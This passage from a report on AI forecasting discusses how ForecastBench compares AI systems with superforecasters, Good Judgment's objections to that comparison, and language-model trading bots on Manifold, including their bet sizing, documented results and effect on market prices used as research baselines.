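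The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and Cassi's system answered different questions in 2026. On market questions, ForecastBench links the two only through the market price, by comparing each forecaster's edge over the market at the time. The comparison therefore understates the system's ability if traders on Manifold and the other platforms became more accurate in those two years, and overstates it if they became less accurate. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

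Other evidence also suggests that the best AI and human forecasters are close in skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's own competition, but by a margin well within chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. On ForecastBench, there is good evidence that the best specialised systems equal the best humans, but not yet that they beat them.

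### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, has disputed the comparison. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points can be checked. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, it argued that some market questions, such as those on commodity prices, are really dataset questions "in market clothing". After the parity announcement, it added two of the institute's own examples in *Not So Fast*: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

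The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about new, one-off events, and these examples fit that description poorly. Manifold's questions at launch had the same problem, with four times as many on sports as on politics before sampling balanced the subjects. But a database that will settle a question doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the answer. Goal records can show who scored more after the tournament, but a forecaster beforehand has to consider injuries, opponents and playing time. The objection is stronger as a warning against applying ForecastBench scores to geopolitical questions with sparse data, which are the kind Good Judgment's clients ask.

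The company also complained that the superforecasters did not work in teams, which is only partly right. About halfway through the nine-day exercise, the organisers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. But each question received only eight forecasts on average, and Good Judgment says even its basic projects use at least 16 people. A larger group might have set a higher standard for the AI systems.

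Good Judgment's figures from April also show why Brier Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. It reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Four months later, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus explains that the benchmark's pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market, so the same edge over the market price earned a lower score.

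The institute did not address copying in its July announcement. The changes it planned for autumn included new dataset questions and questions about numerical ranges, but it announced no change to how it chooses market questions.

The institute's headline results also do not include a separate score for Manifold. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and resolutions with the source of each question, so anyone could calculate one for the AI systems. A Manifold score for the superforecasters would be much less informative because, if Manifold supplied a quarter of their 57 resolved market questions, it would be based on about 14 forecasts.

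## AI bots that trade on Manifold

ForecastBench measures a model's edge over the market price by comparing scores. The same edge can appear as profit for a trading bot, a program that bets through Manifold's API. Manifold has had many bots for years, but most follow fixed rules and do no forecasting. Little has been documented about bots that get their probabilities from a language model. The best-documented one placed 913 bets on a single day and lost a little mana.

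### From a forecast to a bet

*ManifoldBot* is an open-source package for building bots that trade on Manifold. A GPT model reads a question and gives a probability, and the program bets if this differs from the market price by at least 5 percentage points.

More elaborate bots search for news first and combine several forecasts. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 prize-winning builders from a tournament in which bots submit probabilities instead of betting. The organisers' template searched a news service, told the model to act as a professional forecaster, and took the mean or median of several answers. Builders often added complexity that did not help, and they found it hard to tell how well their bots worked. One of the most successful builders attributed their success to good research. To answer a question about a number of cities, that builder's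 bot took a screenshot of a web page and counted 29 dots on it.

A program places a bet by sending Manifold the question's identifier, an amount and a side. It can add a limit price and an expiry time, or ask for a simulated result without betting. It can also subscribe to a live feed of every new bet on the site, which lets it react as soon as someone moves a price.

How much to bet depends on the pool. Suppose it holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares with p = 0.5, so that the price is 50%, and the bot's forecast is 60%. Leaving aside fees and limit orders, the bot should buy YES until the price reaches 60%, because every share up to that point costs less than 0.60 mana. With p = 0.5, the pricing rule keeps the product of the two holdings at 10,000:

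YES shares left in the pool: √(10,000 × 0.4/0.6) = 81.65
NO shares left in the pool: √(10,000 × 0.6/0.4) = 122.47
cost: 122.47 − 100 = 22.47 mana
YES shares bought: 100 + 22.47 − 81.65 = 40.82
expected profit: 0.6 × 40.82 − 22.47 = 2.02 mana

If the pool were ten times as large, a bot would earn about 20 mana from the same forecast, so profit depends on liquidity as well as accuracy. It also depends on luck, because this bet either gains 18 mana or loses 22. A bot would need about 390 independent bets like it before its expected total profit was twice the standard deviation.

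The average share costs about 0.55 mana, so the trade makes money on average only if the true chance is above 55%. This break-even point is halfway between the price and the forecast, as it is with ForecastBench's adjusted score.

A cautious bot would buy less if it used Kelly betting, a rule that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. It would stake about 20 mana here if its account held 1,000 mana, and about 11 if its account held 100.

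### Rules and labels

Manifold allows bots to trade, with a limit of 500 requests a minute from one IP address, and may suspend access for excessive use. Each account's public record has a field for marking the account as a bot. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* (2024), an unofficial guide, tells builders to open a separate account for the bot and to get the label by submitting a request to change Manifold's public code. Some bots probably don't have the label if builders have to ask for it.

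The guide also mentions a fee of 0.25 mana for each trade through the API. Manifold's newer documentation lists only a fee of 1 mana for each comment.

Some users want stricter rules for bots. In a Manifold discussion about restricting bots on sports questions, one user argued that 20 bets by ten people would have brought a question far more attention than 80 bets by one bot.

### The bots on record

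According to *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), many bots have made a lot of mana, but mostly through technical trading. Some buy whenever a price falls low enough, and others exploit price differences between nearly identical questions. Among the bots in the unofficial guide, Yuna uses live odds from bookmakers, and Botlab bets against new and unprofitable users.

The guide's example program compares two questions on whether Joe Biden would win the 2024 election. When their prices differ by more than 2 points, the program bets YES on the cheaper one and NO on the other, which requires no forecast of the election. If a YES share costs 0.40 mana on one question and a NO share costs 0.50 on the other, the pair costs 0.90 and pays 1 mana whoever wins, provided both creators resolve their questions the same way.

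By early 2024, language-model bots were competing in a Humans vs. Bots tournament with a prize of 250,000 mana. *Mantic Monday* reported that the bots seemed to be making small profits, with a GPT bot in the lead. The tournament was still in progress, so these results are weak evidence of skill.

One entrant, Nermit, was based on a system from the company FutureSearch. The system prompts a model for a reference class and its base rate, then for recent news, and then for a final probability. When asked whether Nikki Haley would win the 2028 presidential election, it gave a plausible 10%, but its reasoning was much worse. It used her record of winning 71% of past elections, mostly in South Carolina, as a base rate, and it seemed to mistake news about the 2024 race for news about 2028.

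The best-documented test is the Motley Bot Challenge, which a user called CDBiddulph ran on Manifold. On 1 December 2024, CDBiddulph picked 1,000 random yes/no questions due to close around the new year. On each question, a bot could bet exactly 1 mana on YES or NO, or skip it, and it had to place all its bets that day. CDBiddulph intended the flat stake to favour bots that could make reasonable forecasts on every question over bots that exploit a few.

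CDBiddulph gave bot builders a year's notice, published a basic bot for them to adapt and offered to pay up to about $50 of an entrant's model costs. However, CDBiddulph's own bot, ClaudeSonnet3539, seems to have been the only entry. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet search results but not the market price. Excluding duplicates and questions it could not trade, the bot bet on 913 questions and lost 24 mana, or 2.6% of its stakes.

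CDBiddulph blamed forecasts that were too moderate. On a question about WWE, the wrestling company, the price was 97% and the model's forecast was 88%, so the bot bet on NO and lost. The model had based its forecast on the question's full five months instead of the one month that remained.

The loss is too small to show that the bot was worse than the market. If every price had been 50%, the standard deviation from luck alone would have been about 30 mana over 913 independent bets, and long shots increase it. One lucky bet on a California earthquake earned 34 mana. The challenge also excluded fees, which at 0.25 mana a bet would have added 228 mana to the loss.

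Cost may help explain why so few people have run such bots. A participant estimated that using GPT-4 on 1,000 questions could cost $100, or 10 cents a question. At the time, users could donate mana to charity at 100 to the dollar, so the expected profit of 2 mana in the worked trade was worth 2 cents.

Using the language model only to find trading opportunities might cost less. *Prediction Market Thoughts part 3*, a post on Manifold, proposes asking a model which pairs of popular questions are correlated, then having a program trade when their prices drift apart. The proposal has no trading record.

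### What a profit shows

The main attraction of profit as a measure is that a bot can't earn it by copying the market price. But profit also depends heavily on the size of the bot's bets. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 55% and the bot's forecast is 90%. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but the true chance is also above the price, so buying a single YES share earns about 0.05 mana on average. If the bot bought from the pool in the worked trade until the price reached 90%, it would pay 200 mana for 267 shares and lose 53 mana on average.

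This may partly explain a result in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). None of the tested models had a better Brier score than Polymarket's prices, yet simulated bets of one share per question were profitable. The forecasts apparently contained some information that the prices lacked. The simulation used the last quoted price, but a real bot's bets would move the price.

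A bot can also profit without good judgement about events. Manifold advises traders that being first to act on news pays well, and a program can be faster than a person. A commenter on the Motley challenge noted that prices on end-of-year questions are often not extreme enough in December, because traders don't update them as time passes. A bot could exploit that using only the date. It could also profit from a badly worded question by guessing how the creator will resolve it, or from Botlab, which gives new users better prices by betting against them.

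An account's balance is an even worse measure because it includes bonuses. Manifold gives users up to 25 mana a day for betting on consecutive days and 1,000 mana for verifying a phone number. A fair comparison would exclude bonuses and divide the profit on bets by the amount staked, but the result could still reflect trading skill as well as forecasting. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a real-money market. Its instructions describe making money either by holding a bet until the outcome or by trading on price movements and getting out before then. A profit made the second way is not evidence that the model predicted the event.

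Play money might also leave errors for a bot to exploit, because nobody earns cash by correcting them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured how long such errors last in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* On 817 Manifold questions, they randomly moved the price up 5 points, down 5 points or not at all. Other traders had undone only 25% of the effect after a week, and 41% after 60 days on questions that were still open.

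These were mostly small markets, with 27 traders on average, and the experiment excluded any question where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana. In markets with more traders than the median, 33% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the other markets.

Play money is probably not the main reason prices recovered only partly. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with 4-point moves on 110 Manifold questions that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and the recovery was again partial. It looked faster than in the main experiment, but these questions were also more active. Among questions with some trading in the previous day, the recovery was 43% with the redeemable currency and 51% with mana.

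Reports from real-money markets are far more dramatic than anything on Manifold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says he believes one founder's statement that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

### Bots and the human baseline

When bots trade in a market, its price is no longer a purely human forecast. Rasooly and Rozzi write that bots do a large portion of the trading on Manifold, but they give no figure, and nobody seems to have published one.

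Researchers could measure bot trading on Manifold from the public bets. A Bloomberg analysis of a real-money market, carried by The Edge Singapore, counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, and the typical other account made 2.2. On Manifold, researchers could combine a rule like this with the bot labels, though they would still count an unlabeled bot that trades infrequently as a person.

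The effect on research depends on what the bots do. If a bot like Yuna keeps a sports price in line with bookmakers' odds, a model tested against that price is in effect being compared with the bookmakers. The price is then a poor measure of what Manifold's users know, though perhaps a harder benchmark to beat. If language-model bots move prices towards their own forecasts, a similar model will appear to agree with the crowd partly because it agrees with other models. A model trained on those prices would also learn from the bots' forecasts.

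A bad forecast from a bot may also have a lasting effect on the price of a thinly traded question. The random bets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment were still affecting prices two months later. Hsieh, Fu and Chen's backtest may already have been affected, because they took its prices on 15 April 2024, while that experiment was under way and bots were already active.

Deleting the bots' bets from a price history would not recover the human forecast, because people bet in response to prices that the bots had helped set. Researchers could instead use only questions on which no labelled bot had traded before the forecast date. Those would probably include many of the least traded questions, where the price is a weak baseline.
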